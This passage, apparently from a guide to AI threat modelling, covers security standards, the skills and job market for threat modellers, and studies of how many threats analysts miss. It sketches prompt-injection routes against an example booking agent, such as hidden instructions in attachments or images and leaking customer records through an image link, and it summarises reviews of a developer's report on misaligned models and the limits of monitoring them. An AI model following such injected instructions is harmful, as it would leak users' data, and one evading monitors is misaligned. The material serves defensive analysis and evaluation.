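In the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos advises teams to document each threat with its likelihood, severity and a list of mitigations from OWASP or MITRE. The analysis should include functions that the system doesn't use. For example, a team building a text-only support service on Claude should still consider hidden instructions in a photograph, because Claude can read images. Sotiropoulos also recommends requiring a completed threat model before a system is approved for deployment.

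The guide is inconsistent about small companies. Of its four scenarios, the booking company most resembles the small retailer in the chatbot scenario, which includes a policy for formal review before each major deployment. But in the scenario about a small team that develops its own language model, the guide treats formal approval as inapplicable to small organisations and suggests reusable templates and free diagramming tools. One developer cannot hold a meaningful approval meeting, so the lighter version is the better fit. The guide presents all its measures as examples and allows other solutions.

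EN 304 223 notes that its Developers and System Operators may also be providers and deployers under the AI Act. Following the standard should help companies meet the Act's cybersecurity duties, but it doesn't prove compliance. The Act presumes compliance only for companies that meet *harmonised standards* that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

### What NIST and ISO add

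NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers harms to people and society as well as security. It divides the work into four functions: Govern (assigning responsibility), Map (understanding the system and its risks), Measure and Manage. It recommends that an organisation record the risks it cannot or will not measure, so that readers don't mistake a missing number for a low one. It also recommends recording the residual risks passed on to buyers and users. The framework has no scoring tables, but NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessments has them. Sotiropoulos considers the framework unsuitable for a very small team, which could instead write a wiki page on how it assesses risks.

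The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The December 2025 draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The last topic could add a threat to the booking company's model, since a competitor might use AI to write convincing messages to the developer and obtain the database password without touching the agent. The profile is more useful for setting priorities across an organisation than for choosing a control for one threat, where *SAFE-AI* is more specific.

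ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for an AI *management system*, the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. It requires a risk assessment process designed to give consistent and comparable results when repeated. A company would have trouble meeting this requirement if two analysts used different rules and scored the same accident 4 one month and 9 the next. Management must also approve the plan for dealing with risks and accept the risks that remain. The standard requires a separate impact assessment covering the effects on individuals and society.

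An accredited body can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, which makes the standard attractive to suppliers who have to answer customers' questions. The certificate shows that the company has a working process, but not that a particular agent is safe, so a careful buyer should still ask for the agent's threat model and test results.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on AI risk management, based on ISO 31000, ISO's general risk standard. It lists possible objectives and sources of risk and relates risk management to the stages of an AI system's life. An organisation new to the subject may find it a helpful introduction, but organisations cannot be certified against it.

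The booking company can use one risk register for all of these standards by adding a column that lists the provisions each entry supports. R-06, the theft of customer records, would support several provisions of EN 304 223, including those on analysing threats, limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems and testing before deployment.

### What an outside reader needs

A written assessment can contain every expected part and still leave a reader unconvinced. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example from frontier threat modelling because outside specialists have examined it closely. One section covers whether a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. The argument consists of eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling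 is sufficient. The section then lists its limitations and gives an overall assessment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

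The conclusion can be right even if the report fails to establish it, but how long it holds depends on the reason for it. An argument based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable. The same would be true of R-06 if its score were low only because the email agent has no shell.

The doubt about detection is more serious, because a test is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe system would also pass it. For example, a test that checked only the booking agent's replies would show no leaks even if records had left through web requests. The analyst should note beside each result what the test would have shown if the risk were high.

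Outside readers also need to know what the writer has removed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this. Companies have good reasons to withhold attack details, but they can still state what kind of evidence is missing and whether it strengthens or weakens the conclusion.

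Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that they relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's comments. This is reassuring about the reviewers' independence, but they could test the report's argument more easily than the facts behind it.

METR had much better access for its next review, published in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

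Successive risk reports can be hard to compare. Anthropic changed two of its risk thresholds between its first and second reports, one for automated AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. It also revised an earlier assessment of non-novel weapons after finding that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months. Dated tests of each control would help readers work out which past ratings such a gap affects.

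METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows how a reviewer can help correct the record. METR argued that the report's case on automated research overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could then see which criticisms the expected changes would answer.

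Outsiders have less control over the commitments behind these reports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped a unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to revise a policy in a fast-moving field, but it means customers who rely on a company's commitment should save a dated copy and check whether the current version still contains it.

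## Which skills does the role need?

An AI threat modeller needs to understand ordinary software security, how language models work inside applications, some probability, and the business that depends on the system. They also need to write clearly. They use these skills in the five tasks covered so far: mapping the system, finding threats, rating them, choosing controls and documenting the results.

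| Task | Knowledge and skill | Weak work | Strong work | How a candidate could show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Operating systems, networks, databases, permissions and prompt assembly; questioning engineers | Copies the supplier's diagram | Checks the diagram against the running system and corrects it | Map a small agent from its code and settings, with an engineer to question |
| Finding threats | Attacks on AI and on ordinary software; imagining both misuse and honest mistakes | Pastes in a list from OWASP | Describes specific paths through this system, including accidents | Search an unfamiliar diagram for problems |
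| Rating | Probability, reading test results, knowing what a loss would do to the business | Rates almost everything High | Gives reasons and names the facts that would change the rating | Explain what a set of test results does and doesn't establish |
| Choosing controls | Access control, software design, costs | Recommends "guardrails" | Blocks the harmful path and keeps the agent useful | Build one control, with a test that fails before it and passes after it |
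| Documenting | Plain writing for different readers; version control | Writes "prompt injection, High" | Writes entries that an engineer can act on without asking for help | Give an entry to an engineer who took no part and ask what they would build |

To map a system, the analyst needs to read settings and enough code to follow one message through it, but doesn't need to be able to train a model. They also need to ask specific questions. If they ask whether the booking company's agent is sandboxed, an engineer may honestly say yes because the shell runs in a container, even if the browser doesn't. The engineer is much less likely to give a wrong answer if asked to show where the browser runs. An interviewer could give candidates a diagram with one false label and see who checks it.

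A threat-finding exercise works best when one diagram contains different kinds of problem. For example, the interviewer could include an attachment that might carry hidden instructions, a password in a file that the agent can read, and an honest request that the agent could easily misunderstand. A candidate from security might find the first two quickly and never ask about the third, while one from machine learning might overlook the password. The interviewer then learns what the candidate needs to study, which is more useful than a single mark.

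A good interview question to test rating skills is what it means if an agent passes 50 tests without leaking anything. A weak answer is that the agent is safe, and a better one is that the true failure rate could still be about 6%, even if the tests were representative. The best candidates would also ask who wrote the tests and whether the attacker could change tactics after each failure. Answering well takes the habit of asking what a result would look like if the system were unsafe, but not advanced mathematics.

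An exercise on controls should include a task the agent has to keep doing, such as sending invoices. Otherwise, the candidate could secure the agent by switching it off. The interviewer can then ask the candidate to get around the control they proposed. Someone who proposes a list of approved email addresses ought to notice that the attacker's address may be on it.

Job advertisements rarely reveal much about the writing and teamwork a job involves, because nearly all of them mention these skills. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) examined 500 job postings in machine learning and 500 in software engineering. Collaboration or communication appeared in 92.0% of the machine-learning postings and in a slightly higher share of the software engineering ones. An employer who cares about documentation would learn more from a writing sample than from a candidate's claim to communicate well.

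### The NICE framework

The US government has published lists of relevant skills, but it has no official job description for an AI threat modeller. The best known list is the NICE framework, which NIST maintains as a shared vocabulary for cybersecurity work. It consists of short statements of tasks, knowledge and skills. NIST groups many of these into *work roles*, which describe kinds of work, and *competency areas*. *NICE Framework Competency Areas*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a competency area as a cluster of related knowledge and skill statements that correlate with the ability to perform tasks in a domain.

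NIST added statements to its AI Security competency area in December 2025. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (NIST, 2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for the area. NIST wrote 38 of these 90 for the release (31 knowledge and seven skill), and the other 52 were already in the framework. This fits the earlier point that much of AI security is ordinary security.

The area is a reasonable syllabus but a poor job description. It covers a learner's ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, which is much broader than analysing a design. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* calls the planned contents a "broad, basic set" of statements. It also has far more knowledge statements than skill statements and no tasks, so someone could learn most of the area's contents without producing a threat model.

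The wider framework includes statements that fit the five tasks reasonably well:

- **Mapping:** "Knowledge of enterprise cybersecurity architecture principles and practices" (K0710)
- **Finding threats:** "Knowledge of adversarial tactics principles and practices" (K0788) and "Knowledge of web application security risks" (K1079)
- **Rating:** "Knowledge of risk management processes" (K0675)
- **Choosing controls:** "Knowledge of access control principles and practices" (K0685) and "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness" (S0479)
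- **Documenting:** "Skill in preparing reports" (S0579) and "Skill in collaborating with internal and external stakeholders" (S0821)

None of these is specific to AI. An employer who uses them would need to add how software assembles a prompt, how an agent's tools get their permissions, and how to test a system that behaves differently between runs.

No work role closely matches the job either. NIST's *Change Logs* record new roles for insider threats, industrial systems and supply chains since 2024, but none for AI. The two roles with the most relevant names are Threat Analysis and Vulnerability Analysis, both reproduced in the University of the Philippines' reference guide, *NICE Framework v2.2.0*. Threat Analysis involves collecting and sharing assessments of cyber threats, which is closer to intelligence work. At the booking company, someone in this role might learn that criminals have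 started attacking OpenClaw. Vulnerability Analysis is closer to auditing, because it involves checking systems for departures from approved configurations, such as a setting that breaks company policy. Neither role's definition includes working out what could go wrong with a design before anyone builds it.

The two roles also share only 23 statements, out of 164 in Threat Analysis and 96 in Vulnerability Analysis. A threat modeller needs parts of both, so an employer who copied either role into an advertisement would leave out much of the job. NIST says that work roles may need to be updated or developed to address AI, so a better match may appear later.

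The December release also removed "Skill in developing technical reports" as "overly broad". This doesn't mean that threat modellers no longer need to write, since "Skill in preparing reports" is at least as broad and remained in the Digital Forensics role in the next version. That version, described in NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), replaced the December release in April 2026. It also handled a vague statement better, by expanding "Skill in creating policies" to specify policies that reflect legal, regulatory and organisational requirements. A similar statement for threat modellers might be "skill in writing risk entries that a developer can implement and a tester can check".

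### The Defense Department's AI Risk and Ethics Specialist

The US Defense Department's own workforce framework includes a closer match, the *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, who assesses the technical and societal risks of AI systems and educates the people who develop them. One core task is to review the security of an AI system's architecture, find gaps and write a plan to address them. Others are to choose measures of risk, decide how to respond to each risk, keep design documents up to date and explain the results to the people affected.

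The list is particularly good on measurement because it requires the specialist to document both likelihood and confidence levels, whereas many risk registers record only likelihood. It also requires knowledge of machine-learning theory, networks, cloud computing, privacy and law.

But the job is much wider than architectural threat modelling. The specialist also checks AI tools against the department's ethical principles and looks for bias. At the booking company, the same person would have to find the open route into the database and determine whether the agent treats complaints from disabled customers fairly. These tasks need different evidence, and someone good at one may have little experience of the other.

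The list also leaves out much of the method, including data flow diagrams and attack trees, and doesn't mention threat modelling by name. Two specialists could therefore meet its requirements while working in very different ways. It lists reassessment after a major change or unexpected behaviour as an additional task, but for AI agents this seems to be a core task, since a single new plugin can undo earlier controls.

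### What employers ask for

Five job advertisements give examples of how employers describe the work, but they are not a survey. Advertisements are also imperfect evidence. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of privacy jobs, treats postings as signals of what organisations value because they may not reflect whom employers hire.

Two of the posts are for the other kind of work with this job title, which concerns severe risks from frontier models. One is the OpenAI post from the first section, with an advertised salary of $325,000 plus equity. The other, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, involves developing threat models and mitigations for AI agents. Its listing, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, is a short summary labelled as AI-generated, so the full job description may include skills that the summary omits.

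The other three are enterprise security posts. IT Jobs Watch's *Threat Modelling and AI Consultant* advertises a contract with a UK financial company. GSPANN wants someone to lead threat modelling across an organisation. ioSENTRIX, a security consultancy, wants someone to review the designs of AI systems.

| Requirement | Frontier-risk posts | Enterprise posts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing threat models for AI | Both | All three |
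| Proposing ways to reduce the risk | Both | All three |
| Working with other specialists | Both | All three |
| National security experience or contacts | Both | None |
| Knowledge of AI alignment research | OpenAI only | None |
| Connecting tests of a model's capabilities to severe risks | OpenAI only | None |
| Using STRIDE | Neither | All three |
| Securing cloud or AI platforms | Neither | All three |

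The requirements the two jobs share are rather general, and the daily work differs. OpenAI's threat modeller forecasts risks from systems that may not exist yet and explains why the company should pay for expensive safeguards. The consultant at the financial company keeps a catalogue of threats, turns them into tests and runs workshops with engineers and managers. According to the advertisement, the consultant also needs to know the EU AI Act and financial rules on keeping services running. A candidate who has spent five years reviewing cloud systems could probably start the consultant's job within weeks, but would need to read a great deal before starting the one at OpenAI.

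Employers also differ on the experience they ask for. ioSENTRIX wants at least three years in threat modelling or secure design, while GSPANN wants 10 to 12 in application security. OpenAI asks for "deep experience" without giving a number and accepts backgrounds in security, national security or safety. GSPANN's higher figure makes some sense because the post is a lead role. But few people can have spent ten years securing language-model applications, so most of that experience has to come from older kinds of software.

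GSPANN's list of duties is also too long for one person to do well. The 14 duties include writing threat models, leading red-team exercises, building security checks into software releases and planning responses to incidents. In a large organisation, several people would do this work. Applicants should ask which duties they would do themselves and which they would only coordinate.

### How large is the skills gap?

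Early research found that people who built machine-learning systems knew little about attacks on them. Around 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. Boenisch and colleagues later studied 72 participants and reported low awareness of security and privacy threats because developers gave priority to making things work. Both studies predate the spread of AI agents and don't show what engineers know in 2026.

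The newer evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals with experience in security, privacy or machine learning. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a machine-learning background was not significantly linked to concern.

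It is easy to read too much into that result. Ten of the 12 people had worked with machine learning, which left only two for comparison. Of the six statistical tests, the two for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little with so few people, and neither security result would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The survey also measured concern rather than skill, and a worried engineer may still not know how to restrict a database account.

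When asked about the STRIDE categories, most participants were least concerned about elevation of privilege and denial of service, which are among the worst problems at the booking company. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, before agents like the booking company's were common, so the answers may reflect the systems people knew at the time. An analyst who learned about AI security in those years should check whether their instincts are out of date.

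In their second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles that reveal a hidden code when solved. In the harder one, students fed false examples to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a cookie. Fourteen of the 15 had done such challenges before. Nine had learned about web attacks that way, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. After the study's two challenges, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security.

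The challenges seem a pleasant way to introduce the subject, but the results don't show that anyone became better at finding threats. They are based on the students' opinions, there was no comparison group, and the researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts". Poisoning a chatbot in 15 minutes is also very different from reading an unfamiliar company's architecture and noticing that someone could poison its data.

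Larger surveys cover security teams in general. NIST's slides *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) include results from the 2025 workforce study by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity. AI was the most common skills need at 41%, risk assessment came third at 29%, and application security came fourth at 28%. The share of respondents reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The slides don't give the number of respondents, and "artificial intelligence" could mean securing AI or using it to catch intruders. The survey is good evidence that security teams want more people who understand AI, but it doesn't show how many need a threat modeller.

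Hardly anyone has studied how long the methods take to learn, so employers have little evidence for deciding how much training a team needs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that little is known about whether practitioners accept the newer threat-modelling techniques or how much effort it takes to fit them into everyday development.

### What must one person know?

No one can be an expert in everything the job touches, but one person needs to have certain skills together. The most important is the ability to trace text from a stranger to the action it causes. The analyst needs to see how an email reaches the model, how the model's output becomes a command, which account runs the command and what that account can reach. If a machine-learning specialist examines only the model and a database specialist examines only the database, each may reasonably conclude that their part works as designed,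 and nobody checks how the two parts connect.

A workshop can combine the specialists' knowledge, and this works quite well when the person leading it knows which questions to ask. Suppose the email specialist says that the agent can write only to customers, and the machine-learning specialist says that hidden instructions sometimes work. Neither fact sounds alarming, but somebody has to see that the two together allow the theft of customer records.

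The same person also needs enough judgement to tell a serious problem from a trivial one, and enough honesty to write "not tested" when nobody has tested something. A colleague can't easily supply either quality. AI tools can draft parts of a threat model, but someone must be able to recognise a bad draft.

A team can supply most of the deeper knowledge. A lawyer can say whether a leak has to be reported, and a database administrator can write the permissions. A statistician can design a large trial, and a red team can attempt the attacks. The analyst needs to know when to ask for help and how to phrase the question. In OpenAI's post, the threat modeller similarly works with separate leads for biology and cybersecurity.

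The division is harder for a very small company like the booking company, whose only developer has to do everything, including the parts they are bad at. An outside reviewer could help a lot in half a day by looking at the diagram, the few worst risks and the permissions of the agent's accounts. That time would be wasted on a general lecture about AI attacks, which the developer can read about for free.

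### Routes into the work

People from security usually need less time to move into the architectural job, because they already understand permissions, networks and attackers who adapt. They tend to lack a feel for how language models behave. They can get some by building a small agent with invented data and printing the full text that the model receives at each step. They should then send the same awkward request 50 times and count the different results. Many security engineers are used to tests that either pass or fail, and need time to adjust to one that passes 47 times out of 50.

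People from machine learning are comfortable with uncertain results and know that a good average can hide rare failures, but they may be less used to thinking about someone who looks for those failures on purpose. A useful first exercise is to create two database accounts with different permissions, connect an agent to each and see what it can reach. They can then put the agent in a container and try to get a file out. They will learn more about limiting an agent this way than by reading more about model training.

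Software developers, auditors and safety engineers can also move into the field. A safety engineer who has investigated industrial accidents may be better than a developer or an auditor at asking how an honest request could go wrong.

This work may be hard to get as a first job. In a 2026 ISC2 survey cited in the same NIST slides, 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level cybersecurity roles over the past year, and only 12% said it had increased demand. But 53% agreed that AI was creating new types of entry-level roles. Both can be true if old routine jobs are disappearing faster than new ones appear. A beginner may do better to take a job in software or security and volunteer to write threat models there.

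### A practice portfolio

The best project for a candidate's portfolio is probably a complete threat model of one small agent that the candidate has installed, with invented customers and no real passwords. It should include the diagram, a few attack trees, a short risk register, one working control, and test results from before and after adding the control. One thorough example is more useful to an employer than ten lists of possible attacks because it shows whether the candidate can connect the steps.

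The candidate should then change something in the system, for example by adding a calendar plugin, and update the threat model. This takes little extra work and shows whether the original document was good enough to maintain. It also helps to include a page on what a reviewer found that the candidate had missed. This shouldn't look careless to an experienced employer, who knows that every threat model misses something and should be more suspicious of one that supposedly didn't.

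Learners can also practise on published cases. The booking company in *MATRA* suits this because its assets, trees and scores are all public. A learner can read only the description of the system, spend an afternoon on their own analysis, then compare it with the published one and learn from the differences. For example, a learner who missed the route through the image link in Telegram would learn one way that data leaves a system. They may also improve on the published analysis, for instance by noticing the problem with the email allow-list.

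Candidates should attack only systems they own or have permission to test. Including an unauthorised attack in a portfolio would show poor judgement, however clever the attack. If a candidate finds a real vulnerability, they should report it privately and describe it in the portfolio only after the maker has fixed it.

### What certifications show

CompTIA, an IT certification organisation, offers an AI security certification called SecAI+. Its section on securing AI systems covers threat-modelling resources such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists. According to SimeonOnSecurity's study guide *CompTIA SecAI+ (CY0-001)*, most exam questions describe a situation, and the candidate must choose the right control or name the attack.

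Passing the CompTIA SecAI+ exam is decent evidence that someone knows the vocabulary and can recognise common problems. An employer can also expect the exam to be run properly, because Knowt's *CompTIA SecAI+ Certification Exam Objectives*, a copy of the exam outline, says that the exam is accredited under ISO 17024, an international standard for certifying people. CompTIA uses expert workshops and industry surveys to help decide what to test.

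Choosing the right control from a list, as in a multiple-choice exam, is much easier than noticing that a system needs one. In real work, the analyst has no list of answers and may have to deal with a wrong diagram, an engineer who has forgotten a setting, and a threat that doesn't appear in any catalogue. A certificate is therefore useful for shortlisting people with little experience, but an employer should still give them a practical exercise. A certificate adds much less for someone who can already show a good threat model.

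Other qualifications suit other jobs, such as auditing. ISACA, a professional association for auditors, has an AI audit credential. CISA's course catalogue describes training for it that covers AI governance, operations and auditing techniques.

Universities can offer more depth through SecureAI, a programme of study that the US National Security Agency launched in 2025. Students learn the basics of cybersecurity and AI, then take six core units, including deep learning, attacks on machine learning and securing AI throughout its life. By July 2026, three institutions had validated programmes. Risk management of AI is one of two optional units, and a programme needs only one of them, which is odd from a threat modeller's point of view. A graduate could therefore know the mathematics behind an attack very well but have had little practice in deciding whether a small company should worry about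 it.

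## How reliable is threat modelling when people or AI tools do it?

Precision and recall measure how well an analyst has found the threats in a system. *Precision* is the share of reported threats that are real, and *recall* is the share of real threats that the analyst reported. Suppose the booking company's system has 40 real threats and an analyst lists 20, of which 16 are real. The precision is 80% and the recall is 40%. The four false threats waste the time of whoever investigates them. Low recall is usually more dangerous than low precision, because nobody fixes the 24 threats missing from the list.

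Precision is easier to measure than recall because an expert can check each reported threat. Measuring recall requires a complete list of real threats, which nobody has for a working system. Researchers normally use a catalogue or an expert's list instead, so an analyst can score 100% on recall and still miss an attack that isn't on the list.

A company can roughly estimate its own recall by having two people model the same system separately. Suppose one finds 20 real threats and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second person found half of the first person's threats, so their 15 may be about half of all the threats, which suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, so they missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to miss the same obscure threats.

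### How many threats do people miss?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2013), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured precision and recall for STRIDE. In small teams, 57 final-year master's students in computer science applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. The students attended lectures on STRIDE, received about 50 pages of documentation and worked from a catalogue of possible threats. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then checked the teams' reports.

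In the third year of the study, the system also had controls on who could log in and what they could do. This made the teams' diagrams much larger.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average precision | 81% | 76% |
| Average recall | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of what the students reported was right, but they found only 36% of the applicable threats. One team, which found 53 of 55, raised that figure considerably. The median team in the first two years found about 26%, and the weakest found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more.

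The students' mistakes varied by category. They missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found, and about half of their repudiation threats were wrong. Because the students missed so many denial-of-service threats, an analyst at the booking company could check heavy database queries a second time.

The students also had little idea how much they had missed, and rated the method's steps as easy or of normal difficulty. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, perhaps because they understood the task better. A team that finds threat modelling easy should probably ask someone else to review its threat model.

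It isn't clear how far these figures apply to professionals, who have more experience than students but not always more training in the method. Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had no more than two hours of training in threat modelling, less than these students received.

The experts' counting method makes the recall figures generous, because a team that described eavesdropping on one data flow got credit for every similar flow. By that rule, an analyst at the booking company who noticed that the agent could email customer records to an attacker might also get credit for the image link in Telegram without having thought of it. But every threat counts equally towards recall, and a team that misses most of a long catalogue may still find the worst few. A recall of 36% therefore does not mean a 64% chance of missing the theft of customer records.

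Even an incomplete analysis can be useful. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that the system would confirm users' identities somehow, although the instructions had asked them to deal with this. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, protection for passwords in transit and sessions that expire. No team repeated the exercise without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

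### Do diagrams help people check threats?

Once the threats are listed, someone has to decide which are real. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with invented ones. Some students also had a data flow diagram. Among students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, having a data flow diagram as well made no significant difference to how well they separated real threats from invented ones. Yet the students considered data flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams.

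The experiment tested whether diagrams help people check threats, but they may help more with finding threats, so the result is not a good reason to stop drawing data flow diagrams. A sequence diagram also contains much of the same information as a data flow diagram, so the second diagram had little to add. The result is better evidence against judging a diagram by how useful people say it is.

### Do methods designed for AI find more?

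Some of the threats people miss are specific to AI, so a method with a better catalogue might help. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three such methods on the small company's email-processing system, which has 10 processes, three of which use a language model, and 27 data flows. They had searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight and chosen three methods, all published in 2024:

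- **AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) Framework** lists threats for four groups of assets: data, models, environments and processes. It combines STRIDE with older attacks on machine learning.
- **ADMIn** sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that adds AI assets, such as prompts, to the diagram and suggests threats from public catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS.

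The researchers applied each method to the parts of the system that involve language models, then matched the results to OWASP's 2025 list of risks.

| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
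| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable categories, and AIaaS covered three. Using all three methods together would have covered only the same four categories as ADMIn alone. Surprisingly, a method published in 2024 for AI services did not cover prompt injection.

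The table doesn't measure recall, because the researchers had no independent list of the system's real threats. "Missed" could mean that a method overlooked a threat or that the system had no threat of that kind. The researchers also left a category blank when they weren't sure that a threat belonged there. But the system depends on language models and other services from Microsoft, so "missed" in the supply-chain category probably means that the method overlooked a threat.

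An analyst who relied on ThreatFinderAI at the booking company would probably find the hostile attachment. They might overlook the third-party email plugin, the agent's unnecessary access to the whole database and the link that leaks customer records. Missing the last two would be serious because the developer can fix both with ordinary software.

### What the developers thought

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues then asked seven of the company's developers to rate each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including usefulness and effort.

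| Quality | Ratings |
|---|---|
| All seven qualities | ThreatFinderAI came first on each |
| Finding threats specific to generative AI | ThreatFinderAI scored particularly well |
| Effort of regular use | ThreatFinderAI did best, and the other two were similar |
| Finding important threats, and threats the team would have missed | AIaaS beat ADMIn |
| Clear actions, and fit with existing work | AIaaS beat ADMIn |
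| Finding threats that involve human behaviour | Every method got its lowest score |

The developers rated AIaaS above ADMIn for finding important threats, even though only ADMIn found prompt injection. The researchers suggest that ADMIn was rated lower because much of it covers attacks on models, and the company rents its models. AIaaS also describes its threats in more detail, and a well-presented list can evidently seem more complete than it is.

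The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats found. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticket system, all of which take little work compared with developing a new method.

The ratings are first impressions, and the effort scores are guesses, because the developers read a report on the three methods but never used them. They also saw the coverage results before giving their ratings, and some of the study's authors work for the company. The study covered only seven people and one system, so it is better evidence of where the methods have gaps than of which method another company should choose.

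### How much access do attackers have?

A threat model can also be wrong because it assumes an unrealistic attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers on six kinds of attack, including poisoning training data and copying a model through repeated queries. All six attacks were possible against some of the respondents' systems, but the papers often assumed that attackers had more access than companies allowed.

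| Attack | Common assumption in research | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | The attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data | About 11% took that share of their data from public sources, and 30% took none |
| Copying a model | The attacker can send 100 to 100,000 queries | 12% had a limit in that range, 37% allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and 16% set no limit |
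| Fooling a model whose inner workings the attacker knows | The attacker has the model and can send it inputs | 4% gave outsiders both |

Some of these mismatches are smaller than they look. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against a company that sets no limit, so about 24% of the respondents' systems would allow it. Similarly, a poisoning attacker who needs to alter 10% of the data can also attack a company that takes half its data from public sources. The survey does support the narrower criticism that researchers should pay more attention to attackers with very little access.

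Grosse and colleagues collected their answers between April and July 2023 and did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The answers therefore mostly describe systems in which a company trained or adapted its own model and decided whether outsiders could query it.

Outsiders can send input to an AI agent's model even if only the developer is allowed to give it instructions. The booking company's customers, for example, do so by email. They don't need training data, the model's files or an account, and the agent's reply may show them how well an attempt worked. It is therefore realistic to assume that someone attempting prompt injection against an agent controls some of the model's input.

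Even with agents, some academic assumptions about what attackers can access remain unrealistic. A customer of the booking company still can't alter Anthropic's training data, so copying a poisoning attack from a research paper into the company's threat model would add a threat that the customer can't carry out. The analyst should write down what access each attack needs, then check who has it.

### What tests of AI tools have measured

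AI tools could help with recall by producing a long list of threats in minutes, but the tests so far give little evidence of how many real threats they find. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested whether language models can sort threats into STRIDE's categories. Leo and colleagues evaluated ThreatForest, which produces a threat model from source code, and Bandara and colleagues evaluated ASTRIDE, which produces one from a diagram.

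| Evaluation | Who ran it | Models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE classification | Researchers at Carleton University, who did not build the models | Eight small models based on Meta's Llama models from 2024 | Correct labels for six threats |
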